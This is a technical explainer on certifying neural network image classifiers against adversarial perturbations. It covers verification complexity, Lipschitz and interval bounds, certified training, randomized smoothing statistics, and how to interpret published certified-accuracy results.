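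A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each had 300 ReLUs, which allows about 10⁹⁰ cases. Their verifier split a neuron only when it had to, and many never needed splitting, so it could prove several properties. One was that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Zhang and colleagues report that finding the smallest harmful change to a single input of such a network can still take several hours.

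Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) explains that the proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a question about a ReLU network. The puzzle is to decide whether the variables in a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

Such a network can represent true as 1, false as 0 and "not c" as 1 − c. The clause "a or b or c" then becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. Inputs between 0 and 1 could raise the total without giving a solution, so the network adds up the clauses and subtracts a penalty of a − ReLU(2a − 1) for each input a. The penalty is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output therefore reaches the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier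 that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below that number could solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe no program can do.

Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is the search for a counterexample. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once, but a proof that none exists may have to go through an enormous number of cases. Modern verifiers often do far better than this worst case, but they also often run out of time. Ladner and colleagues report 2026 results for a set of deliberately hard problems about certified training. One tool took 481 seconds to prove a property that no other tool proved, and many other problems ended with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

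### The Lipschitz check

A test that needs much less computation uses the Lipschitz constant L of the margin, which is its steepest slope. If the margin at the input is greater than L × ε, it stays positive throughout the ball. In the two-neuron network, the margin is steepest where both neurons are active. There it equals 0.6 − 2x₂, so L = 2 in the ℓ2 norm. The certified radius at (1, 0) is therefore 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.3, which happens to be the exact radius.

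Designers rarely know the true L of a large network, so they multiply the constants of its layers. In the example, the first layer stretches distances by √2, the ReLUs don't stretch them, and the last layer stretches them by another √2, so the product is again 2. It equals the true L only because the network is so simple. Brau and colleagues note that for ordinary trained networks the product is typically far too high, which makes the certified radius very small. They instead build the network from layers that each have a constant of at most 1, then train it for large margins.

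Even an exact L can give a radius much smaller than the true distance, because L is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. At the input (−1, 0), both hidden neurons are 0, the margin is again 0.6, and the check again gives 0.3. The nearest input at which the margin reaches 0 is (−0.2, 0.8), which is 1.13 away. The slope of 2 occurs only in a different part of the input space.

Checking such a certificate requires knowing what L refers to. If it is the constant for the whole list of scores, the ℓ2 radius is the margin divided by √2 × L, because one score can fall while another rises. The norm also matters, because an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε has corners at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from its centre, where d is the number of inputs. An ℓ2 radius of 0.3 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.21 in the two-input network, and for a photograph with 150,000 colour values the divisor is nearly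 390. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) accordingly describes Lipschitz bounds as most effective for ℓ2 threats.

### "Not certified" does not mean "vulnerable"

The true ℓ∞ limit is 0.30 for both of the inputs in this table. The entries show how far each method can certify them:

| Method | Input (1, 0) | Input (0.2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.15 | 0.20 |
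| CROWN, slope chosen by the rule | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| CROWN, best slope | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Branch and bound with exact bounds | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The network is the same throughout, so all the differences come from the methods. When an incomplete method fails to certify an image, the image may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose, and the failure alone doesn't show which. For ordinarily trained networks, the cause is usually a loose bound. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) report in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that verification succeeds for only a small percentage of the images on which attacks fail.

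Kaulen and colleagues explain that when tools in the verifier competition disagree about a property, the tool that reports a violation has to supply an input that violates it. The organizers then run the network on that input. Buyers could apply the same standard when a supplier says that a rival's network "could not be certified", and ask for a counterexample before treating this as a defect.

A failed attack is equally inconclusive. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that an attack with 200 gradient steps and 10 random restarts failed to get misclassified at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search then found a change of the same size that made the network classify it as a two.

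### Training networks to be provable

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to fit the training images but does nothing to keep the bounds tight. Adversarial training makes networks harder to attack, but De Palma reports that verifiers still cannot certify them in a reasonable time, even with branch and bound on graphics processors.

The two-neuron network becomes easier to certify if h₁ = ReLU(1 − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(1 + x₂), with the same formula for the margin. Around (1, 0) the margin is still 0.6 − 2x₂, but x₁, which cancelled in the margin, no longer widens the ranges of both neurons. The IBP bound therefore improves from 0.6 − 4ε to 0.6 − 2ε, and IBP now certifies the input up to ε = 0.30. Baader, Mirman and Vechev give an example of two networks that compute the same function. Interval analysis finds the true range, [0, 1], for one but a wider range, [0, 1.5], for the other.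 Whether a proof succeeds thus depends on the weights as well as the function, and training can search for weights that make it succeed.

Gowal and colleagues do this by computing IBP ranges for the scores of every training image. They then construct the worst case by combining the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class. The training loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary error on the unaltered image and the error on these worst-case scores. Training starts with ε = 0 and all the weight on the ordinary error, then changes both gradually because the method is otherwise unstable.

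Training made the loose bound nearly tight on these networks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, IBP failed to certify a correct label for 68.44% of the test images, and a solver that needed far more computation failed for 67.96%. At ε = 2/255 the difference was larger, 55.88% against 49.98%. IBP training was also fast, taking 3.5 seconds for one pass through the training set of handwritten digits, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a rival method with tighter bounds.

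Tighter bounds describe the worst case more accurately, but training with IBP consistently produces better networks, as Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. They cite an analysis by Jovanović and colleagues that attributes this to two properties of the training loss. The loss should be continuous, so that a small change in the weights never makes it jump, and its sensitivity to the weights has to suit step-by-step optimization. Of the relaxations in that analysis, only IBP had both properties.

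CROWN's slope rule can make the bound jump. At the input (0, 0) with ε = 0.2, both neurons of the original network receive values between −0.4 and 0.4, which is exactly where the rule switches. If a tiny change in a weight shifts the range for h₁ slightly down, the rule sets the slope to 0 and the bound on the margin is about 0.2, but if the range shifts slightly up, the slope is 1 and the bound is about 0. Training takes small steps in the direction that seems to improve the loss, and such jumps make that direction unreliable. The IBP bound stays at about 0.2 in both cases.

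IBP training greatly reduces accuracy because the weights have to keep every range narrow. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, Gowal and colleagues' IBP-trained network misclassified 84% of unaltered images, compared with 49% after ordinary training. The certificates covered changes of only 1/255.

More recent methods therefore mix IBP with attacks. De Palma describes a simple version, CC-IBP. For each training image, an attack searches for a low margin, IBP computes a lower bound, and the loss uses a weighted average of the two. For the original two-neuron network at (1, 0) with ε = 0.2, a perfect attack finds 0.2 and IBP gives −0.2, so the average is 0.1 if IBP gets a quarter of the weight. The average may lie above or below the true minimum, so engineers still have to certify the trained network, usually by branch and bound.

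De Palma improves these results further by using a second network as a teacher. The teacher has only had adversarial training, so it is accurate but hard to certify. The student learns to imitate the teacher's internal activations while the mixed loss keeps the student's bounds tight, and it ends up with far more certificates than the teacher. The method still uses IBP, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods.

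Gowal and colleagues note that certified training against the bounds of one verification method can make a network provable only by that method. They therefore used a complete solver to compare networks, to avoid favouring those whose training matched the verifier.

### What interval analysis cannot prove

Mirman and colleagues showed that even the right training cannot always make a network provable with intervals. Their counterexample has three points on a line, with 0 in class A and −2 and 2 in class B. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can give the correct label at every distance below 1 from each point, but no ReLU network of any shape lets interval analysis prove this for all those distances.

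The margin is positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it must be 0 at the class borders, −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two different inputs, then the computed range of some interval strictly between them includes that output. So some interval strictly inside (−1, 1) has a computed range that includes 0. The proof therefore fails for any ball around 0 that contains this interval, even when the network's answer is correct throughout the ball.

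An earlier theorem limits what this result rules out. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for every continuous function on a bounded region and every tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has IBP ranges that are correct to within that tolerance. Some network is therefore provable on the three points at radius 0.99, and another at radius 0.999, but no single network is provable at every radius below 1.

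Mirman and colleagues present the impossibility result as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, then about 60% versus 95% on CIFAR-10. This seems too strong, because those certificates used a fixed radius, and the theorem doesn't rule out provable networks at a fixed radius. The theorem that such networks exist offers little reassurance, because its proof builds the network from small bumps on a fine grid over the whole input space, and for photographs that grid would have more cells than any computer could store. Neither theorem shows how accurate a provable network of practical size can be.

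Their result for networks with one hidden layer does apply at a fixed radius. It concerns points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating labels. At radius α, interval analysis cannot prove any such network robust on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, so at radius 0.5 it fails for nine or more. If robustness does not have to be proved by interval analysis, one hidden layer is enough for any number of points.

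Linear relaxation overcomes some of these limits. Baader, Müller and colleagues show that for convex functions of one input, such as |x|, there are networks whose range it computes exactly, which is impossible with IBP. With two inputs, however, no finite ReLU network that computes the larger of x and y gets exact bounds on every box, even from the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately. The exact range is easy to find by hand, since it runs from the larger of the two lowest values to the larger of the two highest. Mao and colleagues show that relaxations which treat neurons jointly can handle this function, and that they become complete if the network is first rewritten with suitable additional neurons. Baader, Müller and colleagues hypothesize that training with tighter relaxations could yield better networks if someone solved the optimization problems.

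## Checking a statistical certificate from randomized smoothing

The deterministic methods need the network's weights, and most scale poorly to large networks. Randomized smoothing needs only the labels that the network gives to many noisy copies of an image, so it works for networks of any size or design. But its certificate is based on a random sample, so it can be wrong by chance. Brau and colleagues count this as one of smoothing's two drawbacks; the other is the large amount of computation it needs.

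The standard version comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). Two earlier groups had proved smaller radii for the same kind of classifier. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence known to work on full-resolution ImageNet photographs. Lipschitz-bounded networks now work on ImageNet too. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite one with a certified accuracy of 41% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, compared with 56% for their own smoothed network at the same radius.

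### From votes to a radius

The method starts with an ordinary network, the base classifier. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and asks which class the base classifier would return most often over all possible noise. That class is the answer of a new classifier, the smoothed classifier. Let pA be the probability that the base classifier returns the most common class, A, for a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier still answers A after any change with an ℓ2 length below

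R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) ≈ 1.96.

Suppose there are only two classes, A and B, and an attacker shifts the image by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies now land where the base classifier returns B. The proof assumes only that the base classifier returns A for a share pA of the original cloud, so it has to cover the worst classifier with that share. That classifier returns A at points that the shift makes rarer and B at points that it makes more common. With Gaussian noise, how much rarer or more common a point becomes depends only on how far it lies in the direction of δ, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Since A has a share pA, the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from the original image, and A keeps its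 majority as long as the attacker moves the image less than that. This is the general formula with pB = 1 − pA.

The four-pixel classifier is linear, and its boundary lies 0.57 from the image (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4). With σ = 0.5, it classifies 87.2% of noisy copies as A, so the formula gives 0.5 × 1.13 = 0.57, which is the exact distance to the boundary.

For other networks the formula can be far too cautious. *Position* describes a hypothetical classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. No change to the input can alter its smoothed answer, yet with σ = 0.5 the formula certifies a radius of only 0.34. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be certified from the vote shares alone, so any improvement has to use more information about the network.

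### The sample and its ceiling

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program runs the base classifier on 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then on 100,000 fresh copies to count the votes for that class. From the count it computes a Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard lower limit for a proportion, which exceeds the true pA with probability at most α = 0.001. Because all remaining votes could belong to the runner-up, it sets the radius to σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). If the lower bound is 0.5 or less, the program returns no certificate.

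The two batches have to be separate. If engineers choose the class and count its votes on the same copies, or keep drawing copies until they like the radius, the stated confidence is no longer justified.

With σ = 0.5, if 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. If all 100,000 agree, the lower bound is 0.99993, because a classifier with that pA would still produce a unanimous sample about one time in a thousand (0.99993^100,000 ≈ 0.001). Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is 3.81, so the radius is 1.91. Using the observed share of 1 instead of the lower bound would give an infinite radius. No image can get a radius larger than 1.91 with this noise, sample size and confidence, however robust the classifier is.

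| Samples, all in agreement | Lower bound on pA | Largest radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 2.17 |

This ceiling makes published figures easy to check. With σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues report a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 29% at radius 1.5 and 0% at radius 2.0. However, a summary table in the same paper lists 19% at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 57%. The 19% is impossible at that σ with 100,000 samples. The full results show that it belongs to σ = 1.0, for which clean accuracy is 44%.

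More noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but makes the pictures harder to recognize. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) points out that Gaussian noise on d values has a length of about σ√d, while the certified radius is at best about 4σ. For a photograph with 150,000 colour values and σ = 0.5, the noise has a length of about 194 and the certified radius is at most 1.91. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base networks on noisy images.

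### Checks on the claim

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the base network. The theorem assumes nothing about the base network, which might even mislabel the clean image, because the smoothed classifier takes a vote over noisy copies of the image and a single point has no weight in that vote. If a supplier certifies the smoothed classifier but the product runs the base network once per image to save time, the certificate doesn't cover the product.

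The product therefore has to add the same noise and take the same kind of vote, but it can choose a label with far fewer than 100,000 copies. In their ImageNet experiments, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify a photograph and 0.15 seconds to label one by a vote of 100 copies. A vote that small can pick the wrong winner, so their labelling program gives no label unless the lead is large enough to keep the chance of that below 0.001. With σ = 0.25, it gave no label for 12% of the photographs when it used 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

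The system must also draw new noise for each input. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume the attacker knows the network's weights but not the noise, which the system draws after the attacker has chosen a change. If a product reused one known set of noise patterns, an attacker could search for an image that the network misclassifies when those patterns are added. The theorem also assumes exact Gaussian noise, which a computer can only approximate, and some attacks exploit the rounding.

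A judge should ask what happens when the system refuses to answer. The certificate guarantees that A would win the full vote anywhere within R, but the win can be very narrow near the edge. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can therefore cause frequent refusals with a change slightly smaller than R, and they suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the lead stays large. By the two-class proof, keeping A's share above 60% with σ = 0.5 reduces the radius by 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.6), or about 0.13.

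The 99.9% confidence applies to each input separately, so among 10,000 images, up to ten on average could receive a false certificate. The share of certificates that are false can exceed 0.1%. If a network were robust at the stated radius on none of the 10,000 images, the program might still certify about ten of them, and all of those certificates would be false.

Stricter confidence, however, only slightly reduces the largest radius that can be certified. To keep the chance of any false certificate among a million inputs below 0.001, engineers can lower α for each input from the usual 0.001 to one in a billion. With 100,000 samples and σ = 0.5, this reduces the largest certifiable radius from 1.91 to 1.77. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depended little on α. A supplier who expects millions of inputs therefore has little reason to keep the usual value.

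The number of test images also matters. *RRISE* puts the cost of certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images with 100,000 samples each at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Cohen and colleagues certified 500. Their best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49%, and two kinds of error affect that figure:

- Some of the certificates may be false. A correction that Cohen and colleagues derive lowers the figure to 48% for those 500 images, with 99.9% confidence.
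- The 500 images may not be typical. Even if they are a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points either way.

The small sample of images is therefore the larger source of doubt, and a judge should ask how the supplier chose the images. As with any certificate, a wrong label may also have a large certified radius, which is how spoofed certificates arise.

### Why smoothing weakens for ℓ∞ changes

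The formula gives an ℓ2 radius, and dividing it by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius. A common ℓ∞ threat model lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Covering those changes takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 for an image of 32 by 32 pixels and 12.2 for one of 224 by 224 pixels. Since 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 3.81σ, σ would have to be at least 3.2 for the larger image, which is more than three times the difference between black and white. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, none of the smoothed classifiers that Cohen and colleagues tested had a certified accuracy above 14% even at radius 1.5, which is less than the required 1.74.

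They suspected that other kinds of noise would give similarly natural guarantees for other norms. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, show why this fails for ℓ∞. A base classifier could add up all d pixel values and return A if the total is below some threshold. Independent noise moves the total by about σ√d, because most of the changes cancel. An attacker who raises every value by ε moves it by ε × d, because none of the changes cancel. In the photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves the total by 194, while raising every value by 1/255 moves it by 590.

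A smoothing certificate has to hold for every possible base classifier, including this one, so for a given σ and vote shares, the certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Changing the shape of the noise hardly helps, because the sum of many independent values is nearly Gaussian whatever their individual distribution. Some shapes are worse, such as uniform noise on each value, which makes the ℓ∞ radius shrink as 1/d.

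That proof covers noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider any noise distribution. The noise must hide every permitted shift, because otherwise some base classifier could detect the shift and change its answer. For ℓ∞ shifts of a fixed size, the noise variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the pixels. Blum and colleagues conclude that using Gaussian noise and dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do.

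*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) treats this as indirect evidence, because proving that the noise must be large does not by itself prove that the classifier must be useless. Its own theorem limits certified accuracy directly. In high dimensions, no scheme that relies only on vote shares can give useful ℓ∞ guarantees beyond the order of 1/√d, even if the noise varies from image to image. Collecting more information might overcome this limit. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) points to one such method, double sampling, which needs extra computation.

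Large noise is less destructive in a high-resolution image, where neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Cohen and colleagues show that averaging each block of 2 by 2 pixels before classification halves the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling the resolution therefore allows twice the σ and twice the ℓ2 radius with the same predictions. Since √d doubles as well, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same under this method.

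Kumar and colleagues say explicitly that the 1/√d penalty does not apply to ℓ2 guarantees, but it is sometimes extended to them. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes an upper limit on the ℓ2 radius that contains the factor 5/√d, and infers that the radius shrinks as d grows. This doesn't follow for Gaussian noise, because the limit also contains a factor close to the noise's typical length, σ√d, so the product stays near 5σ in any high dimension.

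### A guarantee averaged over inputs

Tight bounds typically take 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input, which *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes as prohibitive, especially for small devices. ProxC, the quick test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, avoids most of these runs by limiting only the average rate of false approvals, in which an input passes although an attacker has changed its label.

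The system approves a picture if the network's score for a single noisy copy of it exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers collect a few hundred unlabelled pictures of the kind the system will receive and run full smoothing on each. Only pictures that smoothing fails to certify can lead to false approvals, so the engineers add noise once to every picture and set the threshold high enough that few of the uncertified ones exceed it.

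The tuning pictures are clean, but the limit has to hold under attack. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore tune the test to a stricter rate. For a limit of 5% and a radius r, that rate is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), which follows from the same worst-case argument as the smoothing formula. With σ = 0.5, it is 2.97% at radius 0.12, 1.60% at 0.25 and 0.41% at 0.5. Lower rates require more tuning pictures, at least 62 at radius 0.25 and 244 at radius 0.5, and make the test reject more pictures. On ImageNet, the test approved 29% of the photographs at radius 0.5, where full smoothing certified 55%, and it could not operate at radius 0.75.

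With full smoothing, the chance of error comes from noise that the system draws after the attacker has acted, so no input has more than a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. With ProxC, the chance of error also depends on the picture. Some pictures may be vulnerable nearly every time, and an attacker can wait for them. If stop signs make up 3% of the pictures a car sees, the 5% guarantee could hold even if an attacker could change the label of every stop sign and get the wrong label certified.

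Errors were uneven across classes. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that about 12% of the approved pictures of cats and deer had not been certified by full smoothing, compared with under 4% of the approved pictures of ships. These figures overstate the danger, because an uncertified picture is not necessarily vulnerable, but an average over all classes would not show the difference between them.

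The limit applies to the average over possible sets of tuning pictures, so the rate for one unlucky set can exceed it. In one ImageNet experiment with a 5% limit, the measured rate was 5.79%. The guarantee also requires that the clean pictures in use come from the same population as the tuning pictures, so a system tuned on summer roads has no guarantee in snow until someone tunes it again.

Engineers can recover the lost approvals by running full smoothing whenever the quick test rejects a picture. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, this combination approved 72% of the pictures and averaged 829 runs per picture, including those for the label, instead of 2,000. Its guarantee still holds only on average, because some approvals still come from the quick test. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend ProxC for tasks that can tolerate a limited rate of error, such as auditing large datasets or deciding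 which inputs need full smoothing.

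## Reading certified accuracy figures

Papers usually summarize certificates as a percentage of a test set, whichever method produced them. Results published in 2026 as the state of the art range from 14% to 86%. Most of that spread comes from the choice of images, norm and radius, so a percentage quoted without them is almost meaningless.

### The best ℓ∞ results

De Palma reports record results for ReLU networks on three image collections. Two of them, TinyImageNet and ImageNet64, contain photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and ImageNet64 has 1,000. The networks have only seven layers, and the verifier could run for up to 600 seconds on each image. "Attacked" is empirical robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks. All figures are averages over six training runs.

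| Images | ε | Test images | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 10,000 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10,000 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 10,000 | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | 50,000 | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

Out of 100 CIFAR-10 images, at a perturbation radius of 2/255, the network mislabels about 18 without any attack. AutoAttack changes the label of another 11, and the verifier certifies 64. About 6 remain undecided because neither the attack nor the proof succeeded.

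De Palma gives the 64.43% a margin of 0.24 points either way, but this covers only chance differences between training runs. Sampling error from using 10,000 test images adds a margin of about 0.9 points. De Palma also tuned the training settings on the same images used for the final scores, as is common in this field. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* tested the effect on CIFAR-10 by tuning on a fifth of the training images instead, and got worse results for every method. Part of that drop may come from training on fewer images, but the paper concludes that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance.

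The record at 8/255 dates from 2022, when SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded network, reached a certified accuracy of 40.39% and a clean accuracy of 54.84%. Extra generated training images can raise its results. With ReLU networks, Gowal and colleagues certified about 32% at this radius in 2018, and new training methods have added only three points in the eight years since. Certified accuracy on ImageNet64 has risen more, from 6% in 2018 to 14%.

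*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* may also rival the TinyImageNet record. It reports gains of about two points in both clean and certified accuracy over earlier work, but it doesn't compare its networks with De Palma's.

### The best ℓ2 results

Lipschitz-bounded networks do better in the ℓ2 norm, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales one to two billion parameters. Most of the network's layers multiply by orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, so the Lipschitz constant stays at 1 however many layers there are. Certifying an image takes one run of the network, with no time limit to choose.

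| Images | Parameters | ℓ2 radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 108/255 | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
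| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet rows are for different networks, because Hu and colleagues trained one for each radius. A supplier who quoted the 57.0% clean accuracy together with the certificates at radius 1 would be attributing the results of two networks to one.

The size of LipNeXt's gain over earlier work also depends on which network it is compared with. At 36/255, LipNeXt certified 41.2% on ImageNet without training on generated images. The best earlier network trained without them certified 37.6%, so LipNeXt is a clear improvement on that result. Another version of the earlier network, trained with generated images, certified 40.7% with 86 million parameters. LipNeXt beats that version by only half a point and has more than twenty times as many parameters.

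LipNeXt's 73.2% and De Palma's 64.43% can't be used to rank the networks, because the two figures cover different sets of changes to an image. LipNeXt's figure is for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, which lets an attacker change one colour value by 36 steps of an 8-bit file, or 1,296 values by one step each (36² = 1,296). De Palma's is for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, which lets an attacker change all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by two steps each. Such a change has an ℓ2 length of 2√3072/255, or about 111/255. LipNeXt's certificates would need that radius to cover De Palma's threat model, and even at 108/255 LipNeXt certifies at most 55.8%. De Palma's certificates also don't cover a three-step change to a single colour value, which LipNeXt's certificates at 36/255 do cover.

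Randomized smoothing still has higher figures on ImageNet. At a radius of 0.14 (about 36/255), Zargarbashi and colleagues certify 56.08% with full smoothing. At radius 1, LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of their 500 images at radius 1.5, and a certificate at 1.5 also holds at 1, so their figure at radius 1 is at least 29%. The best smoothing results are probably higher still. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) attributes state-of-the-art performance to diffusion models, which are image generators used here to remove the noise from each copy before the network classifies it.

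Hu and colleagues respond that a smoothing certificate can be false, and that even a 0.1% chance of this makes the method unsuitable for security-critical uses. They add that lowering the chance would require many more noisy copies. The need for more copies seems overstated, since the same number can give a far lower chance of error with only a slight reduction in the largest certifiable radius. Their objection to the amount of computation smoothing requires is stronger, because that computation has limited most tests of the method to 1,000 images or fewer.

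The highest figures need the most care. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 86.1% at radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3, while an earlier smoothing method in the same comparison falls from 69.8% to 29.2%. These radii are in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes to the input, so the figures aren't comparable with those for ℓ2. The new method also calculates the vote shares from a locally linearized version of the network instead of counting votes. Accepting the figures as certificates for the real network requires a proven limit on the error of that approximation.

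### A network that is hard to attack and hard to certify

De Palma also compared the adversarially trained teachers with the students that learned from them, which have the same seven-layer design. The certified figures in the teacher and student columns are for the first 500 test images, because verifying the teachers takes so long. The last column gives the same students' results on the full test set.

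| Images and ε | Teacher: clean / attacked / certified | Student: clean / attacked / certified | Student certified, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23 / 73.26 / 1.2% | 81.55 / 70.71 / 64.4% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16 / 41.62 / 0.0% | 55.13 / 36.80 / 35.8% | 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18 / 34.17 / 17.4% | 43.78 / 32.30 / 32.6% | 27.88% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30 / 25.34 / 0.0% | 28.17 / 17.87 / 5.6% | 13.96% |

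At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher withstood AutoAttack slightly more often than the student, but the verifier certified only 6 of the 500 images for the teacher and 322 for the student. *LiST* (2026) notes that true robust accuracy lies between the certified and attacked figures. The student's must therefore be between about 65% and 71%, while the teacher's could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%.

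The teacher may be robust on most of those images, but the verifier ran out of time before it could prove this. Alternatively, AutoAttack may have missed adversarial examples that exist. The figures are consistent with either explanation, or with a mixture of the two.

The student's results offer some evidence for the first explanation. At 8/255, the student still classifies 36.80% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, and the verifier certifies 35.52%, so the attack can have missed adversarial examples on at most about 1.3% of the images. An attack that misses so few on one network probably doesn't miss them on nearly all images for another network of the same design. But certified training may make a network easier to attack thoroughly, and many defences that were later broken had scored well against the best attacks of their day. It is reasonable to believe that the teacher is fairly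 robust, but that belief can't be the basis for a certificate.

A better verifier could narrow the range without any change to the network. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) introduces a new way to compute bounds for ℓ2 changes. On its CIFAR-10 benchmark networks, the new bounds alone certify more images than strong earlier verifiers do with branch and bound. A supplier's certified accuracy can therefore rise from one year to the next while the product's robustness stays the same.

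### The price in clean accuracy

The student gains certificates but makes more mistakes than the teacher on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 7 points below the teacher's at 2/255 and 23 points below at 8/255. The total loss of accuracy is larger, because adversarial training had already made the teacher less accurate than ordinary networks, which reach about 95%.

Whether the student's lower accuracy on unattacked images is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose, very pessimistically, that an attacker could defeat the teacher on every image. At 2/255, the student would give more correct answers overall only if more than about 9% of all inputs were under attack. At 8/255, the share would have to exceed about 39%. (If q is the share under attack, the student gives more correct answers at 8/255 when 55.13(1 − q) + 35.52q is greater than 78.16(1 − q).) The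 teacher would therefore make fewer mistakes in a system that is rarely attacked. But this calculation counts every mistake equally, and an attacker may choose the moment when a mistake does the most harm. A car maker might therefore accept many harmless errors to rule out a few dangerous ones.

Certified accuracy alone does not show this choice. On TinyImageNet, De Palma's student has a certified accuracy of 27.88% and a clean accuracy of 43.78%. An earlier network trained with a method called MTL-IBP has almost the same certified accuracy, 27.73%, but its clean accuracy is only 35.97%. In other cases, neither network is better on both measures. Hu and colleagues list an older CIFAR-10 network with 49.0% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 and 71.6% clean accuracy. Their own network, trained on the same data, has 43.3% certified accuracy at that radius and 85.0% clean accuracy.

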